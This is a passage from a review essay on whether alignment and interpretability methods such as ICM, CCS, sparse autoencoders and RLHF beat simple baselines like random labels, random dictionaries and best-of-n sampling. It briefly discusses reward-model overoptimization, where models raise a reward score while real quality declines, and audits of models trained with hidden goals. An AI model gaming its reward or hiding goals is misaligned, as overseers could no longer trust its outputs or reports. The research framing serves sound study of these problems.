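(61 − 51) / (68 − 51) = 10/17 ≈ 0.59

On Alpaca, a single example with a random label scored within one point of the best result with true labels. Across the three main datasets, prompts with two random labels recovered 53 to 93% of the gap.

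To recover more, Shrivastava and colleagues used bootstrapping. The base model first labeled some examples without help, and they used its predictions as the labels in eight-example prompts for a new batch. The predictions for that batch went into 128-example prompts, which they used for the final test. Between rounds, they made the labels logically consistent. For a math problem, they took the solution the model rated most likely to be true, marked every solution with the same numerical answer "true", and marked the rest "false".

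| Method | Gap recovered by prompting | Gap recovered by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

In the fine-tuning column, the model made predictions with randomly labelled prompts and trained on those predictions over several rounds, not on the random labels themselves. Even predictions made without any examples were nearly good enough for fine-tuning on Alpaca and GSM8K, once the team made them consistent.

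Random labels don't always help. On the gender task, they made accuracy clearly worse than using no examples, although one round of bootstrapping then matched the true labels. The gap between using no examples and using true labels was also too narrow on this task to give a meaningful share recovered by random labels. Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% accuracy without examples and 78% with true labels, whereas Wen and colleagues had reported about 65% and 80%. Shrivastava and colleagues were unsure why the results differed, but one possible cause is a stray space at the end of the original prompt, which leads Llama models to predict a number next instead of a word.

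TruthfulQA has a different problem, which affects both ICM and the baselines. The consistency rule for this dataset treats two answers to the same question as equivalent if they have the same true label. For example, one question asks for Europe's biggest city that does not host the national government, and the dataset includes London, Rome and Moscow as wrong answers. The rule forces all three to get the same label, so if the model labels one correctly with high confidence, the others get the correct label too.

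### Cost and reproducibility

ICM recomputes the predictability of all its existing labels each time it evaluates a new one, so labelling 256 examples takes at least 33,000 runs of the model, and labelling 1,000 takes at least 500,000. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four high-end processors to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model. Bootstrapping with up to 128 examples per prompt labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, because its compute grows only in proportion to the number of examples.

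They also failed to reproduce ICM's results with the original code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished a batch of 256. On the gender task, it reached about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Stopping at the peak would have been cheating, because finding it requires the true labels. ICM's inventors confirmed that the settings matched theirs, and other researchers told the team of similar trouble. The comparison therefore uses the published ICM scores, which came from prompts with the stray space.

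However, ICM has worked for at least one other research team. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used it in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* to predict how people in a given country or political party would answer survey questions. ICM used a base model to label example questions for each group, and a chat model read those examples before answering new questions. With Llama-3.1-70B, ICM's labels gave 71.7% accuracy on an international survey, compared with 71.2% for the real majority answers. On a survey of Americans, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. Smaller models did less well, and with OLMo-3-7B, ICM's examples were worse than no examples on three of four datasets.

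Mahbub and colleagues also have the best evidence that coherence matters. They randomly altered ICM's labels so that the same number were correct but the labels fit together less well. Accuracy fell by about eight points on both surveys, and on the international one it fell to the level reached without examples. Wen and colleagues had found a similar effect on their own tasks.

This shows that coherent labels are better than equally accurate incoherent ones, but it doesn't show that ICM's search is needed to find them. Bootstrapping also tends to produce labels that fit together, because the model predicts each new label from its own earlier ones. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats bootstrapping as an approximation to maximising coherence. It attributes ICM's extra computation to predicting each label from all the others instead of only from earlier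 ones. Mahbub and colleagues did not use bootstrapping as a baseline, and each of their ICM searches took four to six hours. Running both methods on the same surveys would be an obvious next experiment.

Fully random labels help on GSM8K, but much more accurate labels did not help on the international survey, probably because the survey answers came from a chat model. Post-training has already taught a chat model to follow a task's format, so examples can help it only through the content of their labels.

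Wen and colleagues' most practical result does not depend on the compute-heavy search either. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, notes that ICM cannot handle long inputs, because many examples have to fit into one prompt. The team therefore used a different version to train a reward model, which scores answers and was used here to train a chat assistant. This version labels everything with the model's own predictions and, where labels conflict, keeps the most confident one and changes the others. Then it trains the model on most of the data, relabels the rest, and repeats. This is close to bootstrapping with consistency. On average, the resulting assistant, based on Claude 4 Sonnet, matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

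### Larger and harder datasets

All of the methods look better because the ceiling, the accuracy from fine-tuning on true labels, is low. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets for GSM8K and Alpaca from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, the ceiling rose by around ten points. Most of the unsupervised baselines gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. The team think that a small training run mostly brings out what a model can already do, and that the model learns something new in a large one. They did not test ICM at this size. If ICM stayed at 77% on GSM8K while the ceiling rose from 78% to 88%, its share of the gap, measured from a floor of 50%, would drop from 0.96 to 0.71.

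The original datasets are also unusually easy for unsupervised methods. Each has about as many true as false examples, every question has an answer, and nothing stands out more to the model than whether an answer is correct. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) removed these advantages and tested randomly labelled prompts, bootstrapping, CCS, PCA and probes with random weights, among other methods. Bootstrapping replaced ICM because it had produced similarly accurate labels with far fewer resources, so the results are only indirect evidence about ICM.

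In one test, a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five points and a change of tense by less than two, presumably because a person's opinion affects the model more. In another test, the prompts were about whether politicians' statements were factually correct. Nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

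Imbalanced training data had more mixed effects. CCS and PCA did much worse after training only on correct solutions, as expected from the last sections' arithmetic on normalisation. But they did about as well as usual, or better, after training only on incorrect ones, which is hard to explain. The task closest to a real safety problem was detecting malicious sequences of computer commands after training on data that were 99 or 100% safe. Only a probe trained with labels on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, had an AUROC above 0.75. It scored 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter one.

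The last difficulty was questions without a right answer. On a mixture of mathematics problems and political value judgements, the unsupervised methods were roughly as confident in the value judgements as in the mathematics. No method dealt reliably with any of the three difficulties. Random labels had shown that good results were easy to get on the original datasets, but different datasets were needed to show how the methods fail.

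### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines by restricting what an SAE's encoder or decoder can learn:

- With a frozen decoder, every direction stays at its random starting value, while the encoder learns.
- With a frozen encoder, what each latent responds to stays random, and only its activation threshold and direction can change.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, directions may turn, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

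They compared these with fully trained SAEs on four tests. The first measured explained variance, the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures. The second measured interpretability. A language model described 200 latents based on the texts that activated them most, and a second model used each description to predict which of 100 texts would activate the latent. The probing test classified texts using a single latent. The editing test replaced some latents for "Paris" with those for another city, such as "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French.

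The paper's headline is that the baselines nearly match trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The detailed results for one type of SAE, on Gemma-2-2B, are less uniform:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions may turn 37° (cosine 0.80) | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
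| Directions may turn 26° (cosine 0.90) | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Directions may turn 18° (cosine 0.95) | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen directions, uniformly random | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen directions, matched to the spread of real activations | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The headline figures come from the best baseline for each task, which was frozen directions for probing and soft-frozen directions for editing. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. Across three layers in two models, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each version was run only three times, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines are as good as trained SAEs.

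On the probing test, where guessing would score 0.5, the best frozen decoder still keeps 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing (0.192 of 0.221). Korznikov and colleagues think the size of the dictionary explains much of this. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will track sentiment or programming language by chance, so a good score for the best latent is little evidence about the rest.

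Editing scores are easier to misread. The score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that does nothing should fail completely on the first and succeed on the second, for an average of about 0.5. The trained SAE scores 0.22 above that, and the frozen decoders only 0.05 or 0.06 above it. In a later layer of the same model, every version, including the trained ones, scored between 0.49 and 0.52, so probably none of the edits there did much.

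### Does a soft-frozen direction learn?

The soft-frozen baseline is the most competitive of the three and the least random. Its directions can turn by up to 37°, but Korznikov and colleagues calculate that this is too little for them to line up with the concepts. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, where almost all directions are nearly at right angles to one another, so by their estimate the probability that a given concept's direction lies within reach of any of the 73,728 starting directions is less than 10^−315.

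The calculation concerns exact alignment, which is more than a latent needs to be useful. Take a starting direction *r* and a concept's direction *f* at right angles to it. The soft-frozen direction can become

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value, as the rule requires, and 0.6 with the concept. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the latent can get some thirty times closer to the concept than chance would bring it. Even the strictest version in the table allows a similarity of 0.31.

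In the table, this freedom seems to matter for reconstruction and editing, so the objection holds for those two tests but not for probing. Letting uniformly random directions turn by just 18° raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69, which is 62% of the way to the fully trained SAE. It raises the editing score from 0.56 to 0.68, about 75% of the way. Probing worked better with completely frozen directions than with partly frozen ones.

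Korznikov and colleagues could reply that ordinary training also moves directions very little at first. After 5% of the training steps, one of their SAEs explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its directions had barely turned. This supports their view that SAEs get much of their score from small adjustments to a random dictionary. But small adjustments to tens of thousands of directions may encode a lot about the model.

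Another problem with the interpretability test is that a latent's score depends on which texts activate it, and the encoder determines this. Both decoder baselines still train the encoder, so their latents could respond to real concepts while adding nearly random directions to the reconstruction. The frozen encoder is the better null for this test, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 (guessing gives 0.5). High interpretability scores therefore seem to require some learning, but not a learned decoder.

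### Artificial data and repeated training

Tests on artificial data with known features give evidence against SAEs without a random baseline. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, as researchers expect in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones.

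The exception was TopK, which allows only a fixed number of latents to be active for each input. It recovered 43% of the features, and 99.9% when all of them were equally common. BatchTopK, another design, recovered 3 of the 3,200 features in that easier setting. TopK's success did not carry over to real activations, where its partly random versions again came close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general.

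In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained the same SAE several times from different random starts. If latents reflect the model, the important ones should reappear across runs. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

They traced this to the first principal component. In the middle layers of many models, a few extremely large values put 70 to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. An SAE can build that direction from many combinations of latents, and its random initialization determines which one it uses. This imbalance also inflates explained variance. For example, one SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

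The instability was partly fixable. When Delisle and Tan removed the first component before training and added it back afterwards, between 73 and 99.5% of the top 50 latents in the affected models reappeared in other runs. But across the whole dictionary, the rate stayed between 44 and 68%. So a poor score against chance can have a specific technical cause, which a better training procedure may remove.

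### Untrained models and earlier sanity checks

Another way to test an SAE is to randomise the model it analyses instead of the SAE itself. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. Automatic scoring rated many of the resulting latents about as interpretable as latents from trained models.

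A model with random weights still turns different words into different activations, so an SAE can find a latent that responds only to "dog", and the description of that latent will be accurate. The concept comes from the text, even though the model has learned nothing about it. An untrained model is therefore a suitable null for interpretability scores, as it was for the sentiment probe described earlier.

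Image researchers had run the same kind of test years earlier. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and separately trained classifiers on shuffled labels. If a map explains what the classifier has learned, it should change drastically in both cases. Maps from some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, hardly changed. They looked convincing largely because they traced the edges of objects, which an edge detector can do without a classifier. Simpler maps based on plain gradients passed, so the tests can distinguish between methods.

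Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, described earlier, train probes on random labels. A linear probe and a small neural network were almost equally accurate at identifying parts of speech, but the neural network was much better at memorising random tags, so its selectivity was lower.

### Random search

Few verdicts on alignment methods rest on random search, but it has been a strong baseline in related work, most clearly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. The random search version is best-of-n sampling, which generates *n* answers at random and keeps the one that the same reward model scores highest. It needs no further training, so comparing it with RLHF shows what the reinforcement learning adds.

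In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser. Human raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the model trained only to imitate people 68% of the time. They preferred answers from the model with reinforcement learning to that same baseline 58% of the time. Choosing the best of 64 improved quality more, but it takes 64 times as much compute to generate each answer, while reinforcement learning uses most of its extra compute once, in training.

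Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when either method pushes too hard, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They measured how far each method moved the distribution of answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-n it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to only 3.2 for 64 samples. Reinforcement learning typically moved much further for a similar gain. With enough optimisation, both methods kept raising the reward model's score while the quality it was supposed to measure declined. Replacing reinforcement learning with best-of-n therefore doesn't fix a faulty reward model.

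Later work extended the comparison to tasks with checkable answers. Wen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which base models, given enough attempts, solved at least as many problems as versions trained with reinforcement learning. The study counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that is right 5% of the time has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 independent attempts, but a user would still need a way to recognise the right answer. The result is therefore better evidence of what base models can do than of how to deploy them.

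In their influential paper *Simple Random Search Provides a Competitive Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) used linear functions to control simulated walking robots. They nudged the weights in random directions and in the opposite directions, then moved towards whichever did better. This matched much more elaborate methods on the standard tasks, with at least 15 times less computation than the fastest of them. The savings let them run hundreds of random seeds, when most studies at the time reported only a handful, and showed how widely results could vary between runs. In adversarial testing, where researchers look for inputs that make a model misbehave, trying many random variations of a request is a similarly natural baseline for more sophisticated attacks.

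## What follows when a method loses to a simple baseline?

When a simple baseline does as well as an elaborate method, it is tempting to conclude that researchers should drop the method. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The task represents what the method is for.
2. The comparison was fair.
3. The experimenters ran the method competently.
4. Further work will not close the gap.

Even if all four hold, the method might have another use that justifies the effort. Much of the debate over sparse autoencoders has been about whether researchers tested them on the right tasks.

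### The exchange between Marks and Nanda

A team at Google DeepMind found that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than SAE probes. In 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, and Sam Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, argued on X about what the result showed.

Nanda said that people had hoped SAEs would find concepts nobody had thought to look for, represent each one crisply, and ideally break activations down completely. He still thought SAEs were promising for finding unexpected concepts, but that was a weaker claim on its own. The team had tested the claims about crispness and completeness, and he thought a crisp, complete decomposition should have produced better probes.

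Marks disagreed that sparse probing tests those claims. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts people understand, probes on a few latents might not generalise much better than ordinary probes. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He didn't really see that as a claim about SAEs, or even about neural networks, and he found the arguments for it somewhat weak.

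A sparse probe could perform poorly even with a perfect dictionary. Suppose a hundred independent cues each count equally for or against a request being harmful, the label follows the majority, and an SAE has a latent that tracks each cue perfectly. A probe limited to 20 of those latents would agree with the label only about 65% of the time, while a dense probe could use all hundred cues.

This objection doesn't apply to the DeepMind team's dense probes on SAE reconstructions, which could use every latent. These probes still did worse on unfamiliar data, whereas a complete decomposition would have lost nothing. The team's evidence against completeness therefore comes from the reconstructions rather than the sparse probes.

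Nanda replied that this experiment was not his only reason for changing his mind. SAEs had also failed at other practical tasks, including "unlearning", the removal of particular knowledge from a model. They missed some concepts and suffered from absorption, in which a specialised latent takes over cases that a general one should cover. For example, a latent for dogs might stay inactive on golden retrievers because the golden retriever latent already covers them. The few successes seemed contrived or involved only discovery. He argued that anyone who justifies SAEs on practical grounds should expect them to help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy with slightly worse performance, but he thought a large gap implied that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

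Nanda's argument is strongest against the idea that a single latent represents harmful intent, since the gap was small for probes with five or more latents. He also acknowledged that the model might not use harmful intent as a concept, in which case the SAE would be working correctly but would still be the wrong tool for this task.

A commenter on the team's post developed that possibility. Suppose the model has its own concept, "schmarmful intent", which correlates at 0.98 with what human labellers call harmful. A probe trained on the labels will find the human concept and win the comparison, but someone trying to predict the model needs the model's concept. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs can predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. That task would be much closer to the purpose of interpretability than matching human labels.

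Marks also asked what to conclude when a baseline performs well. The task may have been easier than it seemed, which would make the SAE's success on it less impressive, or interpretability as a whole may be less needed because other methods can do the same work. Which conclusion applies depends on the baseline. In Anthropic's auditing game, searching by meaning turned out to be a good alternative to SAEs, which suggested to him that understanding training data requires less interpretability than he had thought. But when researchers used logistic regression to find spurious cues in datasets, they were reading the probe's direction to learn something, so the credit went to a different interpretability method. He considered a probe used only for classification to be ordinary machine learning.

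The two researchers differed less about SAEs than this suggests. Marks agreed that people who had hoped for an exhaustive and accurate account of a model's computation should become much more pessimistic. He had never relied on that hope, and thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a vague version of it should already be useful.

He also did not think discovery was the main benefit, attributing only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding unanticipated problems. He thought most of the rest lies in overseeing a model's reasoning when no available data isolate the part that matters. For instance, it may be hard to collect examples that distinguish a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what its user believes.

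Marks's example of such a method was SHIFT, in which people read the latents behind a classifier and remove irrelevant ones. He and his colleagues used it to stop a classifier of short biographies from relying on gender, without data labelled for gender. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than expected, and became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. He still thought almost no other technique could be applied to the problem without labels. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise in practice if developers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

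*Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, a post that grew out of the exchange, argues that an insight gains support when it solves a problem nobody else can solve, even a toy one. Its sequel, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, adds that standard machine learning is better suited to problems that are easy to detect from behaviour. By these criteria, detecting harmful requests was a poor choice of task, since people can label them and an ordinary probe already detected them almost perfectly.

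Others disagree about whether practical tasks should decide the matter. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends "proxy tasks", such as finding the hidden goal of a model trained to have one, to stop researchers from fooling themselves. Barez, Haklay and colleagues similarly want to judge the field by whether its insights lead to concrete decisions and interventions elsewhere. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises this approach and describes basic interpretability research as a long-term bet that understanding will prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance. If so, no current task represents what the methods are for, and neither losing to a baseline nor beating one proves much.

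### Discovery and detection

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs fail at acting on known concepts and succeed at discovering unknown ones. In detection and steering, someone chooses the concept in advance, for example to check whether a text mentions dogs. Discovery means finding the concept that answers a question, such as what makes people click on a headline. That concept may be a familiar one like surprise, which an editor understands but may not know attracts readers.

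They give two reasons why SAEs should do better at discovery. A probe needs a concept to look for, whereas an SAE produces a long list of candidates that researchers can search. Mistakes also matter less in discovery. If a latent for surprise misses half of the surprising headlines, a detector built on it misses them too. But once researchers have used the latent to come up with surprise as a hypothesis, they no longer need it, because people or a language model can label the headlines directly. Those labels should also reveal if the hypothesis is wrong.

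Their examples include work by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic on how a language model writes rhymes. The model completed a line ending in "grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". As soon as it had finished the first line, latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active. This suggested that it had planned the rhyme in advance, and intervention experiments supported that explanation. (The study used close relatives of SAEs.)

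The distinction also affects how much weight to give a series of failures. Smith and colleagues thought that no single negative result was strong evidence, but that good applications should be easy to find if SAEs were a big step forward. Suppose a major advance would beat its baseline on half of all tasks, and a minor one on 15%. One loss then multiplies the odds of a major advance by 0.59 (0.5/0.85), and three independent losses multiply them by 0.20. But if all three tasks involve known concepts and SAEs are unsuited to those, the losses are not independent, and together they may provide little more evidence than one loss would.

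Peng and colleagues drew their distinction after seeing most of these results, so its success in sorting them is weak evidence for it. It also doesn't fit every case, since the gender cue in the biographies was a known concept, yet Marks thought interpretability might help because there were no labels. Whether SAEs have an advantage at discovery depends on how they compare with other discovery methods.

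### Generating hypotheses

The best evidence for such an advantage comes from Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. The same five people wrote the position paper. Their method, HypotheSAEs, looks for features of a text that predict an outcome:

1. Convert each text into an embedding, a single vector that summarises its meaning, and train a small SAE on these vectors.
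2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty just strong enough to leave 20 latents in use.
3. Show a language model texts that activate each chosen latent strongly or weakly, and ask what concept distinguishes them. Generate three descriptions and keep the one that best predicts the latent's activity on other texts.

Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention being surprised get more clicks". The method selects latents before anyone knows what they mean, so a description must preserve a latent's predictive value. Let *S* be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a feature. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Movva and colleagues proved that

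S(description) ≥ S(latent) − δ

where δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the share of texts without the latent or without the concept, whichever is lower).

For example, suppose a latent and its concept each appear in 5% of texts, the latent has *S* = 0.20, and precision and recall are both 0.9. Then δ is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105, and the description must have a value of at least 0.095.

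Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic groups similar texts into topics, NLParam trains a small neural network and uses a language model to describe its parts, and HypoGeniC prompts a language model for hypotheses directly. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset, and a language model marked which held-out texts fitted each one. The researchers then ran a regression on all 20 and counted the hypotheses that were still statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Near-duplicates add little to such a regression, so a method with more varied hypotheses tends to get a higher count.

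| Method | Headline clicks | Restaurant ratings | Party of speaker in Congress | Total significant (of 60) | Cost on Congress data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

Movva and colleagues gave the baselines an advantage by allowing them up to 50 times the cost and running time of HypotheSAEs. Even that budget limited NLParam and HypoGeniC to 20,000 training examples, while HypotheSAEs used 200,000 restaurant reviews and 114,000 speeches. Extra data can't explain the result on headlines, where HypotheSAEs had its largest lead, because every method could use the whole training set there. The choice of models was less favorable to HypoGeniC, which ran with its default, GPT-4o-mini, while HypotheSAEs used the more capable GPT-4o to describe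 latents.

On restaurant reviews, HypoGeniC predicted ratings slightly better overall than HypotheSAEs, explaining 78% of their variance compared with 76%. But its most predictive hypotheses nearly restated the rating, such as that the reviewer was disappointed with the meal. HypotheSAEs found more specific causes for complaint, such as food poisoning and rude staff.

The method also improved on earlier research. A study of speeches in Congress had listed 300 phrases typical of one party or the other, which predicted the speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. In a larger run, HypotheSAEs generated 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were significant. Adding those 33 to the phrases raised the AUROC to 0.74, and 28 remained significant after controlling for the phrases. Peng and colleagues report that selecting entries directly from the embeddings, without an SAE, produced worse hypotheses, so the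 SAE contributed something. A dictionary of random directions, described in the same way, would be a more demanding control.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found similar advantages in other kinds of text analysis. In one experiment, they hid ten texts with planted correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 others. Their SAE method recovered the correlations, but a language model asked to look for them did so inconsistently when the order of the texts changed.

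They also developed an SAE pipeline for comparing models. In their own tests, it found larger differences than pipelines built only on language models, at between a half and an eighth of the cost. For example, it showed that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. But when Kempf and colleagues later adapted the pipeline and compared it with an improved language-model pipeline, the two performed about equally well.

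The two studies measured success differently. Jiang and colleagues used the difference in how often a behaviour appears in each set of responses. In the terms that Kempf and colleagues use, this is roughly

difference = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A behaviour scores 0.10 if it appears on 10% of prompts and always in the predicted model, or if it appears on every prompt but is stronger in the predicted model only 55% of the time. Kempf and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by measuring frequency and accuracy separately. They also compared only two models at a time. Jiang and colleagues had found that a judge confirmed more of the SAE's hypotheses when they compared one model with nine others, but not when they compared two models. The SAE's advantage may therefore depend on comparing many texts, which also lets it reuse its earlier processing. Nanda is a co-author of both papers.

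SAEs can therefore beat reasonable baselines on some discovery tasks, but not all. The successes also involve finding out what a collection of texts contains. HypotheSAEs used embeddings of headlines and speeches, so its results give little evidence about whether SAEs reveal how a language model reaches its answers.

### Fairness, skill and room for improvement

Critics often object that these comparisons are unfair because a supervised probe learns from labels for the concept and an SAE does not. This is a good objection to the test on artificial activations, which compared single latents with supervised probes. It is weaker against the 113-dataset study and the work on harmful requests, where SAE probes and logistic regression learned from the same labels. The SAE probes were still at a disadvantage because an SAE discards some information, but that is a property of the method that any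 practitioner using it has to accept.

When someone has no labels, SAEs should be compared with other unsupervised methods. One participant in the discussion with Marks grouped SAEs with clustering and was unsure whether SAEs were the best way to generate hypotheses. Some alternatives don't need access to a model's internals, and others avoid the resource-intensive first step of training an SAE.

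The choice of layer may also have affected the results of the 113-dataset study, which took all its activations from one layer. A concept might correspond to a few clear latents at one layer and be spread over many at another. Logistic regression can combine many weak signals, so an unsuitable layer would probably hurt a probe limited to 16 latents more than it would hurt logistic regression.

It can be hard to tell whether a team ran a method competently, because small choices sometimes have large effects. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the true features with 20 active latents allowed, but 23.4% with 50. On a real model, nobody knows the true features, so a team could make the worse choice without noticing. When SAEs were used for steering, choosing better latents nearly doubled their score at one layer. That was still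 only about half the score of prompting, so the choice of latents explained only part of the loss.

A single comparison can't show whether a gap will last, but the reason for the gap may help predict this. An SAE can't add information to an activation, so it has little chance of overtaking the best ordinary probe when labels are plentiful and representative. In steering, prompting may even extend its lead, because developers train each new model to follow instructions better. Gaps caused by faulty dictionaries are more likely to shrink. Smith and colleagues thought Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of different sizes, had made substantial progress on absorption. They also said it was extremely hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones, and predicted that SAEs would remain useful in some situations.

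### Four possible conclusions

When a method loses to a simple baseline, the method may be useless for the task, one of its components may contribute nothing, the metric may be uninformative, or the benchmark may be too easy. Further experiments can help tell these explanations apart. If removing a component does not hurt performance, that component contributes nothing, at least on this task. If a version that has learned almost nothing scores nearly as well as the trained one, the metric is not measuring what researchers thought. If methods that tied on the old data score differently on harder data, the old benchmark was too easy. If the benchmark can distinguish good methods from bad ones and the method still adds nothing, the method is useless for the task.

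This table gives the best-supported conclusion for each of the main comparisons so far:

| Comparison | Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CCS and PCA | Idle component | PCA kept the contrast pairs, dropped the loss and retained most of the accuracy |
| SAE probes and logistic regression | Useless for the task | With labels available, SAE probes gave no average benefit |
| SAE steering and prompting | Useless for the task | Prompting still won after researchers chose better latents |
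| Probes and word counts on synthetic texts | Benchmark too easy | Vocabulary alone identified most concepts |
| SAE and language-model pipelines for model diffing | Benchmark too easy | A language model could read the relevant differences in the outputs |
| True and random labels in prompts | Benchmark too easy | Showing the format of the task recovered much of the gap |
| ICM and bootstrapping | Idle component | Bootstrapping produced similarly useful labels without the expensive search |
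| Trained and partly random SAEs | Uninformative metric | With tens of thousands of random directions, some latent will probe well by chance |
| SAEs on trained and untrained models | Uninformative metric | Latents can be interpretable even when the model has learned nothing |
| Guided backpropagation on trained and random classifiers | Useless for the task | The maps hardly depended on what the classifier had learned |
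| Random search and reinforcement learning on simulated robots | Benchmark too easy | Linear functions were enough to control the robots |

The CCS loss was unnecessary only in the original setting, and even there it may have added about two points. With activations from a different token, PCA often failed where CCS worked. In ICM, the search was unnecessary, but coherence still mattered, because making labels less coherent lowered accuracy even when the same number were correct. The comparison also relies on published ICM scores that Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce.

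For partly random SAEs, the verdict applies mainly to the probing test. The interpretability and editing scores did detect some learning.

The ordinary probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly, so an SAE couldn't show a clear advantage. But "too easy" doesn't explain why the SAE probes did worse, so "useless" is a reasonable verdict for this task, as it is for steering cooperative models. Neither verdict applies to HypotheSAEs, because in both cases someone had already chosen the concept.

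Model diffing is the least certain entry, because the two pipelines tied and each found differences that the other missed. Both also failed to find the planted assumption about users' gender, because it did not appear in the outputs.

The audits of models with hidden behaviour do not yet support any of the four conclusions, because the tools that read activations had less suitable prompts than the best prompting tools.

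## How fast were the verdicts, and did baselines decide them?

Three of the four methods in this table were tested against a serious baseline within eight months of publication. The fourth, sparse autoencoders, went more than a year without such a test. A comparison counts as telling here if a simple method did well enough against the new method, whether by nearly matching it or by beating it, to make people doubt the new method was worth the trouble.

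| Method | First publication | First telling comparison | Interval | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | December 2022 | Random probes, March 2023; PCA, May 2023 | 3 to 5 months | Proof that the loss cannot identify truth, December 2023 |
| SAEs on language models | September–October 2023 | Prompting, January 2025; logistic regression, by March 2025 | 15 to 18 months | A Google DeepMind team changed its priorities, March 2025 |
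| ICM | June 2025 | Random labels and bootstrapping, January 2026 | 7 months | Tests on harder datasets, March 2026 |
| SAE-based model diffing | August 2025 (post), December 2025 (paper) | Improved language-model pipeline, February 2026 | 2 to 6 months | The SAE paper appeared at ICML 2026, a leading conference |

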